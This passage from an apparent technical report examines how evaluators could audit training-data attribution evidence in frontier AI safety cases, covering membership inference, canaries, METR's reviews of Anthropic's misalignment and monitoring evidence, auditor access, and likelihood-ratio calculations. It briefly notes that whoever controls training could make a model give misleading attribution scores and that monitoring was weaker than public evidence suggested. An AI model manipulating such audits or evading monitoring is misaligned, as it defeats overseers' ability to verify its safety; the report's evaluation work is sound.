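A developer could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular computation on the committed data produced these parameters, without revealing the data. Anyone could check the proof quickly, but generating it is slow. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes of proving time per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and a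 frontier model is thousands of times larger.

Counting tokens is a simpler but coarse check. The number of training steps multiplied by the batch size in tokens should equal the developer's declared token count. For a model trained on 12.504 trillion tokens, an audit accurate to 0.1% would leave 12.5 billion tokens unaccounted for. The biosecurity fine-tuning run in Bergson used 130 million tokens, about a hundredth of that.

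The evaluator also has to confirm that the checkpoint supplied for attribution is the model in the safety case, which can be done by comparing hashes of the two sets of parameters. Matching hashes do not rule out manipulation, because someone who controls training may be able to train the model to give misleading attribution scores without much visible change in what it does.

### What membership inference can prove

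Membership inference tests the finished model for signs of a document, so it doesn't rely on the developer's list. But Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that it can't give convincing evidence that a production model was trained on an ordinary document. A convincing test needs a known false positive rate. Measuring that rate would require training the model many times without the document and counting how often the test still reported it. Outsiders don't know the full data or the recipe, and they couldn't afford the training even if they did.

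Researchers often instead run the test on documents the model can't have seen, such as articles published after training. Zhang and colleagues object that new articles differ from old ones in topic and date. A test that only recognised recent events could separate the two sets perfectly without measuring whether the model was trained on them.

Their second objection holds even when the two sets match. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain document would still, by chance, predict it well. The test would give a false positive for half of those models. But if the same models predict all the comparison documents badly, the measured false positive rate would be zero. The comparison measures the error rate across many documents for one model, but showing that a model was trained on a particular document requires the error rate for that document across many models.

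Some researchers use unpublished drafts as the comparison, which removes most differences of topic and style. But once an author publishes an article, other people quote and discuss it, and a model can learn its content from what they write without training on the article itself.

Zhang and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence sound: watermarks that the author added before publication, long passages that the model reproduces, and random canaries. A canary is a planted text that the evaluator picks at random from a set of alternatives. Suppose the evaluator writes 1,000 versions of a sentence that differ only in a serial number and plants one of them. If the model never trained on it, the model has no reason to prefer that version, so the chance that it ranks first is at most 1 in 1,000. In general,

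false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where X is the set of alternatives and the test counts any rank from 1 to k as a detection. Nobody has to retrain the model to know this rate.

Canaries can therefore help the evaluator check whether the developer trained on the corpus it showed. If the evaluator plants them throughout the committed corpus and the model assigns them higher probability than similar strings that weren't planted, the developer evidently trained on the parts that contain them. Canaries can't be used to detect data the developer added from elsewhere, which could make an inability claim false.

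Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, offer a more favourable view of comparison documents, under stated conditions. They split each document into chunks, score each chunk for signs that the model trained on it, and combine the scores so that a few telling passages can stand out. They then compare the document's score with the scores of n calibration documents that the model is known not to have seen:

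p = (1 + number of calibration documents scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

This is a calibrated p-value, meaning that if the model did not see a document, the chance that the document's p-value is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. The framework uses false discovery control to decide which of m documents to flag. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is no more than rq/m, and flags the documents up to that rank. With q set to 10%, on average no more than 10% of the flagged documents should be ones the model did not see.

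An audit with too few calibration documents may be unable to flag any dangerous ones. To flag just one of 100 documents at q = 10%, the framework requires a p-value of 0.001 or less, which is impossible with fewer than 999 calibration documents. If the corpus contained only one dangerous document, a developer who supplied 99 calibration documents would be certain to get a report with no flagged documents.

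The guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that swapping a calibration document with an unseen document under investigation leaves the joint distribution of scores unchanged. If the real distribution differs from an exchangeable one by at most δ in the probability of any event, each error bound rises by δ. With a δ of 0.1, a test with a nominal 5% error rate is guaranteed only to have an error rate of at most 15%. In one of the experiments, on medical questions and answers, a calibration set with too many long answers pushed false discoveries above the 10% target when a tenth of the records were from the training data.

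If Niu and colleagues' condition holds, it answers Zhang and colleagues' first objection but not the second, because the guarantees cover the choice of documents for one fixed model, not repeated training. A cooperative developer can come close to exchangeability by setting aside random documents from every source before training. An outsider who must use documents published later still faces the same differences in topic and date.

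Neither paper gives a developer a way to prove that a document was absent from the training data. The tests assume that the model was not trained on a document and look for evidence that it was, so a negative result is informative only if the test usually detects documents the model was trained on. The framework's detection rates vary widely.

| Documents tested | Model | Share detected at a 1% false positive rate |
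|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from pretraining | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 15.6% |
| Synthetic text from fine-tuning | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 15.2% |
| Medical questions and answers from fine-tuning | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 53.5% |

The detection method fails to flag 84.4% of the scientific papers that the Pythia model was trained on, and it correctly leaves 99% of other papers unflagged. The absence of a flag is therefore very weak evidence that a paper was not in the training data. When the researchers applied false discovery control to collections made up entirely of training papers, they identified only about 11–13% of the papers.

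Testing a whole collection is more sensitive than testing papers individually. When half of the papers in a collection of 100 came from the training data, the collection-level test detected a difference essentially every time, although the framework could identify fewer than 10% of those papers. But in the synthetic-text experiment, when only a tenth of a collection came from the training data, the test missed the difference at least 73.8% of the time. A few dangerous documents among many harmless ones would be even harder to detect.

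### What METR saw that the public did not

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. The reviews cover automated research and misaligned behaviour rather than attribution, but they show how much an outside review depends on what the reviewer can see.

Anthropic's February report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. It drew on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed without it. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in a survey about use of the model as negative, which is much like treating a document with no score as harmless.

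In October, three METR researchers reviewed another section of Anthropic's August report, using the full internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, though mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

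METR then got much more access. Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk team, plus hardware and office space, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

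In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. More access therefore didn't mean that the public saw more. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

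An attribution audit would probably involve more redaction, because a training corpus is a trade secret and the flagged documents may be dangerous to publish. The evaluator should at least be free to report how many flagged documents it read in full, how many the developer withheld, and whether its conclusion depends on material the public can't see.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that auditing can work well yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and wants the evidence to be public. Attribution claims can be more precise than most. For example, a developer can state that its method missed no more than 5% of planted documents, and an evaluator can check this. Documents about making weapons are poorly suited to full publication, but a developer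 could publish its queries, error rates and coverage without revealing the documents.

### Access under current rules

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist. An agreement to hire an auditor does not by itself entitle the auditor to inspect a training corpus.

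The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary, but more specific about testing. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any. Evaluators should get adequate access, information and time, but what counts as adequate depends on the evaluation. The code doesn't require companies to give every evaluator the full corpus, the data order or the intermediate checkpoints.

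The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary describes the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, so it is far too coarse for checking individual documents. The European Commission can demand documentation, evaluate a model, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it on the Commission's behalf, but an evaluator hired by the developer doesn't gain these powers.

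Evaluators therefore have to negotiate most of the access they need, and they have to do it before training begins.

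## Calculating how much a result should move a judgement

Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and the developer then presents a null attribution result. The evaluator should become about 87% confident, on assumptions fairly generous to the developer. Nobody can measure all the inputs precisely, but working through the calculation shows what limits the result's weight as evidence and which improvements would be worth making.

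### Measuring the weight of evidence

An evaluator who feels confident in a claim after seeing some evidence may have felt nearly as confident before. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, therefore measure the weight of evidence by how far it moves confidence from its starting level (the prior) to its new level (the posterior). Assurance 2.0 is their method for writing and checking assurance cases, the wider family that includes safety cases. For a claim C and evidence E, two of the measures they discuss are:

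Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Keynes's measure compares the posterior with the prior. Good's measure uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update a judgement, the evaluator converts the prior probability P to odds, P / (1 − P), and multiplies the odds by the ratio. Confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so evidence with a ratio of 2 raises the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%.

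Evidence can look impressive and still have a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a team that wants to show that its test oracle, the means of judging whether a program passed each test, is sound. The team validated the oracle extensively, but against the previous version of the program, and the requirements have since changed slightly. An oracle that is unsound for the new version could have done just as well on the old one. An attribution result from a checkpoint saved before the final round of fine-tuning has the same defect for anything the model learned in that round.

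Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a piece of evidence is from what it means. A developer may establish beyond doubt that no scored document passed the threshold, but the evaluator cares about whether the model lacks the capability, so the likelihood ratio has to be calculated for that claim.

### Confidence in a whole argument

Small doubts add up quickly in an argument with many parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an expanded part of the cyber template from Goemans and colleagues. This part supports the claim that a developer would detect a new type of cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims cover detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. Each has a side-claim, and another side-claim joins the three, for a total of seven components.

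If the seven components are independent and all of them must hold, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. Reaching 95% overall then requires about 99.3% in each, because 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. With 95% in each, confidence in the whole is only about 70%. Barrett and colleagues got almost the same requirement from a more cautious method that adds up the doubt about each component. They expect developers to find 99.3% very hard to reach, and a full safety case has far more than seven components.

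In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who invented the two methods, no longer recommend either for general use, because the calculated confidence falls as an argument gains levels, almost regardless of its content. A more thorough case can therefore score worse than a less thorough one. They do think multiplying is exactly right for the part Barrett and colleagues studied, since each step there depends on the success of the one before.

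Multiplying also suits the inside of an attribution argument, where a single broken link is enough to make a null result meaningless:

- The query represents the dangerous task.
- The scores predict what retraining would do.
- The developer considered the right groups of documents.
- The scored corpus is the one the model trained on.
- Reviewers dismissed only harmless documents.

An evaluator who is 95% sure of each link, and who treats them as independent, should be 77% sure that the whole chain holds.

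Many people who write assurance cases professionally distrust such figures. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Only two had used such a method on a real system, whereas all 19 relied on review and 12 looked for defeaters. The sample came from the researchers' professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

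Some interviewees doubted that experts can reliably turn what they know into the numbers a method needs. One imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident and then having to prove it. Another objection was that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust numbers in other branches of engineering will trust this one too. The only enthusiastic interviewee had found that experts give more useful answers when they react to a draft figure, even a wrong one, than when they start from nothing.

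### A ratio for null attribution results

A simple model of a null attribution result needs three inputs. The model and the values below are illustrative, and none of the values comes from a study.

- **a** is the chance of a null result if the model lacks the capability. It is less than 1 because some false alarms survive review. Take 0.9.
- **s** is the share of the ways of having the capability that leave traceable support within the analysis's coverage. Take 0.5.
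- **d** is the detection rate, the chance that the analysis reports support when there is traceable support to find. Planted documents can estimate it. Take 0.8, which matches the loosest miss rate proposed earlier for supporting evidence.

If the capability is absent, the chance of a null result is simply a. If it is present, a null result can come about in two ways. The capability may have left traceable support that the method missed, which has probability s(1 − d). Or it may have left none within coverage, in which case the analysis has nothing to find and comes back null as often as it would for a harmless model, which contributes (1 − s)a. The likelihood ratio is therefore

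LR = a / [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)a]

With the values above, this is 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.45), or 1.64. The result is easier to see with 1,000 hypothetical models. The evaluator is 80% confident that each one lacks the capability, and 800 of them do lack it.

| | Null result | Support reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the capability | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Has it, with traceable support | 20 | 80 | 100 |
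| Has it, without traceable support | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 models with a null result, 720 (87%) lack the capability. The other 110 are dangerous, and the method's own misses account for only 20 of them.

The same likelihood ratio applies wherever the evaluator started, but the conclusion also depends on the starting point. Someone who began undecided, at 50%, should move to 62%, and someone who began at 95% should move to 97%. For comparison, Bloomfield and Rushby describe an expert who goes from neutral to confident, which they represent as 50% and 90%. That change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9, and they call the support "rather lukewarm" by Keynes's measure.

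A weak method moves the judgement much less. The trained scorer in *DataDignity* found the source for 17.7% of indirect questions. If an attribution method had that detection rate, the ratio would be 1.04, and 80% would rise to 81%.

### Why coverage sets a ceiling

A perfect method would not help as much as a developer might hope. If d is 1, the term for missed support disappears, a cancels out, and what remains is

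largest possible LR = 1 / (1 − s)

When half the routes to a capability leave nothing to trace, no attribution method can achieve a ratio above 2. The table gives the ratio for several values of s and d, with a fixed at 0.9. The last column shows the confidence an evaluator who started at 80% would reach with a perfect method.

| s | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.95 | d = 1 | Confidence if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
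| 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.43 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 1.89 | 2.00 | 89% |
| 0.7 | 1.45 | 2.20 | 2.95 | 3.33 | 93% |
| 0.9 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 10.00 | 98% |

A developer at s = 0.5 and d = 0.8 gains more by raising s to 0.7 than by eliminating every miss (d = 1). The developer may therefore do better to spend money on scoring more data or writing queries for neglected steps of the risk model than on a more accurate method.

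That also has a limit, because s is the share of routes that leave traceable support anywhere in training, multiplied by the share of that support that falls within the part the developer examined. If each share is 0.7, s is 0.49. The developer can push the second share towards 1 by scoring all the training data, but the first depends on the kind of danger and doesn't change with more scoring.

The first factor may be high for a procedure that a model could only have learned from a few specific documents. It is probably very low for the novel-weapons threshold, where the danger lies in judgement and original ideas. If s is 0.1, a null result from a perfect method raises confidence from 80% to less than 82%.

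It also helps to convert confidence into risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this, in which P is confidence in the safety argument:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model with the capability poses a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and a model without it poses none. If the evaluator is 80% confident that the model lacks the capability, the overall risk is 1 in 50,000. The null result lowers that estimate to about 1 in 75,000. This reduction of a third is worthwhile, but the sketch by Buhl and colleagues used a limit of 1 in 10 million. To meet that limit, the evaluator would have to be 99.9% confident, and moving from 80% to 99.9% requires a ratio of about 250. Even with perfect detection, all but 0.4% of the routes to the capability would have to leave traceable support within coverage.

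### When the analysis does find support

A report of support moves the judgement much further than a null result does. In the table of 1,000 models, the analysis reports support for 170, of which 80 lack the capability, so the evaluator's confidence that the model lacks it drops from 80% to 47%.

| Measure | Null result | Support reported |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, starting from 80% | 87% | 47% |
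| Likelihood ratio for inability | 1.64 | 0.22 |
| Good's measure (logarithm to base 10) | 0.21 | −0.65 |
| Keynes's measure (logarithm to base 10) | 0.04 | −0.23 |

The two outcomes move confidence by different amounts because the evaluator expects one more than the other. Someone who is 80% confident should expect a null result 83% of the time, so getting one should change their confidence only slightly. Their average confidence after the test, weighted by the probability of each outcome, has to equal the original 80%, so the rarer outcome must change it more.

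The false alarm rate affects how much a finding should move a judgement far more than it affects a null result. If reviewers cut the chance of a false finding from 10% to 1% without losing any true ones, a null result would still raise confidence in the judgement from 80% to 87%, but a finding would now lower it from 80% to 9%. Retraining a small model without the flagged documents can help weed out false alarms, so it is worth doing after a finding.

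The calculation also assumes that the evaluator would have been told if the method had found something. Suppose the developer tries three methods, each with the same error rates and with independent mistakes, and reports only one that gives a null result. A harmless model produces at least one null result almost every time, and a capable model does about 74% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.64 to 1.34, so an 80% probability that the model is harmless rises to 84% instead of 87%.

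### When the evidence overlaps

By the time an evaluator sees an attribution result, a filtering record has often done some of the same work. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for what a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence, E₂, strengthens the case for a claim most when it would be surprising given the first piece, E₁, alone but unsurprising if the claim is also true. In software testing, for example, another success is unsurprising after one batch of successful tests, so a team should look for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code.

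A good filter removes the documents that attribution would be best at finding. Suppose that before filtering, 70 of every 100 routes to the capability would have left traceable support. If the filter closes about 57 of those 70 and none of the other 30, about 13 of the remaining 43 routes are traceable, so s falls from 0.7 to 0.3. With a and d unchanged, the ratio for a null result falls from 2.20 to 1.30.

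If the evaluator is 80% confident after taking the filtering record into account, the null result raises that to 84%. An evaluator who forgot about the overlap and used a likelihood ratio of 2.20 would count part of the filtering evidence twice and arrive at 90%. The formula also gives 84%, since the evaluator should already expect a null result 86% of the time after the clean record.

Capability tests can change s in either direction. A thorough quiz on specific facts rules out many traceable routes, so attribution has less to add. Tests of general problem-solving rule out more untraceable routes, which makes a later null result more informative.

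Safety engineers have studied this problem for decades under the name of multi-legged arguments, in which two or more separate lines of argument support one claim. The UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station used a two-legged argument about its protection software. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) explain that if two legs each give 90% confidence and are independent, together they give 99%. They think such independence is unlikely in practice. In a later report, Bloomfield and Rushby show that two legs that each give 49% confidence give 74% together if they are independent, but can give anything from 49% to 98% depending on how far they overlap.

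At the bottom of that range, the second leg addresses only doubts that the first leg has already addressed. A filter, a capability test and an attribution query that share one list of dangerous topics come close to this case.

Running a second attribution method has a similar drawback. Multiplying two ratios of 1.64 gives 2.68, but the ratio can't exceed 2 when s is 0.5. Even if the two methods make unrelated mistakes, the combined ratio is about 1.9. The second method can detect some of the support that the first one missed, but only where support exists.

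Bloomfield and Littlewood describe a comparable limit in software testing. If a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided the tests were realistic. If they are only 99% sure the tests were realistic, a cautious calculation doubles their doubt from 1% to 2%. More tests of the same kind can never bring that doubt below 1%.

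Doubt about an attribution analysis works the same way. A broken analysis will probably return a null result about as often for capable models as for harmless ones, so the evaluator should multiply s by the chance that the analysis is sound. If the evaluator is 77% confident that all five links listed earlier hold, an s of 0.5 becomes 0.39. The ceiling then drops from 2 to 1.63 and the ratio from 1.64 to 1.43.

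A second leg can lower overall confidence in a safety claim, even when it is entirely supportive. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an argument that combines testing with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. In one reasonably plausible case, the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third, but in others it lowered confidence despite being entirely supportive. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

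Suppose a model answers some virology questions correctly, but attribution analysis finds no training material that supports even those answers. The most likely explanation is a faulty query or an incomplete index. If the developer used the same index to compile its filtering record, the null result is a reason to trust that record less.

### The objection from false precision

Nobody has measured s, so a ratio of 1.64 is a guess, and the two decimal places make it look more precise than it is. Diemert and colleagues' interviewees would recognise this problem. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical risk threshold for much the same reason, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves, in their 2020 paper, mostly advised against putting numbers on the weight of evidence.

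A more elaborate guessing procedure does not solve this problem. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI language model, play experts in different fields and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. Across ten repeat runs, the panel put the chance that evaluators would bias their tasks under pressure at 66%, plus or minus 4 points. The panel had done well on 100 forecasting questions about world events, but researchers could check those answers against what happened, which they cannot do for this estimate. The small spread shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that the estimate is right, because copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes.

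Judgements expressed in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. They contrast this with the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low while engineers expressed serious doubts in words.

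The better reply is to use ranges and see which conclusions hold across them. Suppose a is between 0.7 and 0.99, s between 0.2 and 0.6, and d between 0.4 and 0.9. The ratio then ranges from 1.03 to 2.17, and an evaluator who started at 80% would end up between just over 80% and 90%. That range is too wide to justify reporting 87% as a finding. But no combination reaches 95%, which would take a ratio of 4.75 and therefore an s of at least 0.79. A developer who thinks its null result should move an evaluator from 80% to 95% has to argue that at least 79% of the routes to the capability would have left support where the analysis looked. Experts in the hazard can debate that claim without any statistics.

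The ceiling is more robust than the ratio because it doesn't depend on a or d. But it assumes that a null result is as likely when a model has the capability through an untraceable route as when it lacks the capability. If capable models set off more false alarms, perhaps because more of their training data concerns biology, the ceiling would be somewhat higher. With s at 0.5 and a null result in 80% of untraceable cases instead of 90%, it would be 2.25.

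A calculation with invented numbers can also reveal a weak point in the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby built a small probability model of software testing using values they admit they made up. Correct software passed 98.5% of the time, but faulty software passed 33% of the time, so the ratio was only 3. The ratio was low partly because of the test oracle. When they added a requirement that the specification be easy to test, which should lead to a better oracle, faulty software passed only 13% of the time and the ratio rose to 7.5. The exact figures mean little, but a team that ran this exercise would know to examine its oracle before running more tests.

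### Proposed grades

Evaluators can summarise all this in a few coarse grades. The grades below are this report's proposal, not an established standard. The last column gives the maximum likelihood ratio for each grade and the most it could raise a starting confidence of 80%.

| Grade | Error rates | Coverage | Reproduction | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | No blind planted-document test, or a 95% bound on the miss rate above 20% for any kind of plant | A training stage is missing, or a step of the risk model that needs specific knowledge has no usable query | Nobody outside the developer has checked the result | 1 (stays at 80%) |
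| Minor support | Bound of 20% or less for every kind of plant | Every stage scored at least in part, with pretraining documents chosen both at random and by a classifier | Outsiders have rerun the code and used their own queries and plants | 1.6 (86%) |
| Substantial support | Bound of 5% or less for every kind of plant | All data likely to bear on the hazard scored, including groups that outsiders chose, and a low estimate for s of at least 0.7 | As for minor support, plus a second method, retrained small models and a check that the corpus is the one used | 3 (92%) |

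The weakest column should set the grade. A developer with a 2% miss rate and no outside checks gets no credit, because the corpus may be the wrong one, and a low miss rate can't make up for that. Bloomfield and Rushby apply a similar rule to whole safety cases. They calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound, so that a high number for one part of the case can't hide a flaw in another.

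The caps are upper limits. Outside experts in the hazard should give a range for s before seeing the result, taking into account the filtering record and the capability tests, and the evaluator should calculate the ratio from the low end of that range. If the ratio is 1.2, the evaluator should use 1.2 for the null result, even if the cap for its grade is higher.

The earlier hypothetical coverage statement for a 30-billion-parameter model would get no credit as it stands, because the developer had no queries for hands-on troubleshooting, which depends heavily on specific knowledge. The statement could still give minor support to a narrower claim about the four steps the developer did examine, if its method passed a planted-document test and outsiders repeated the work.
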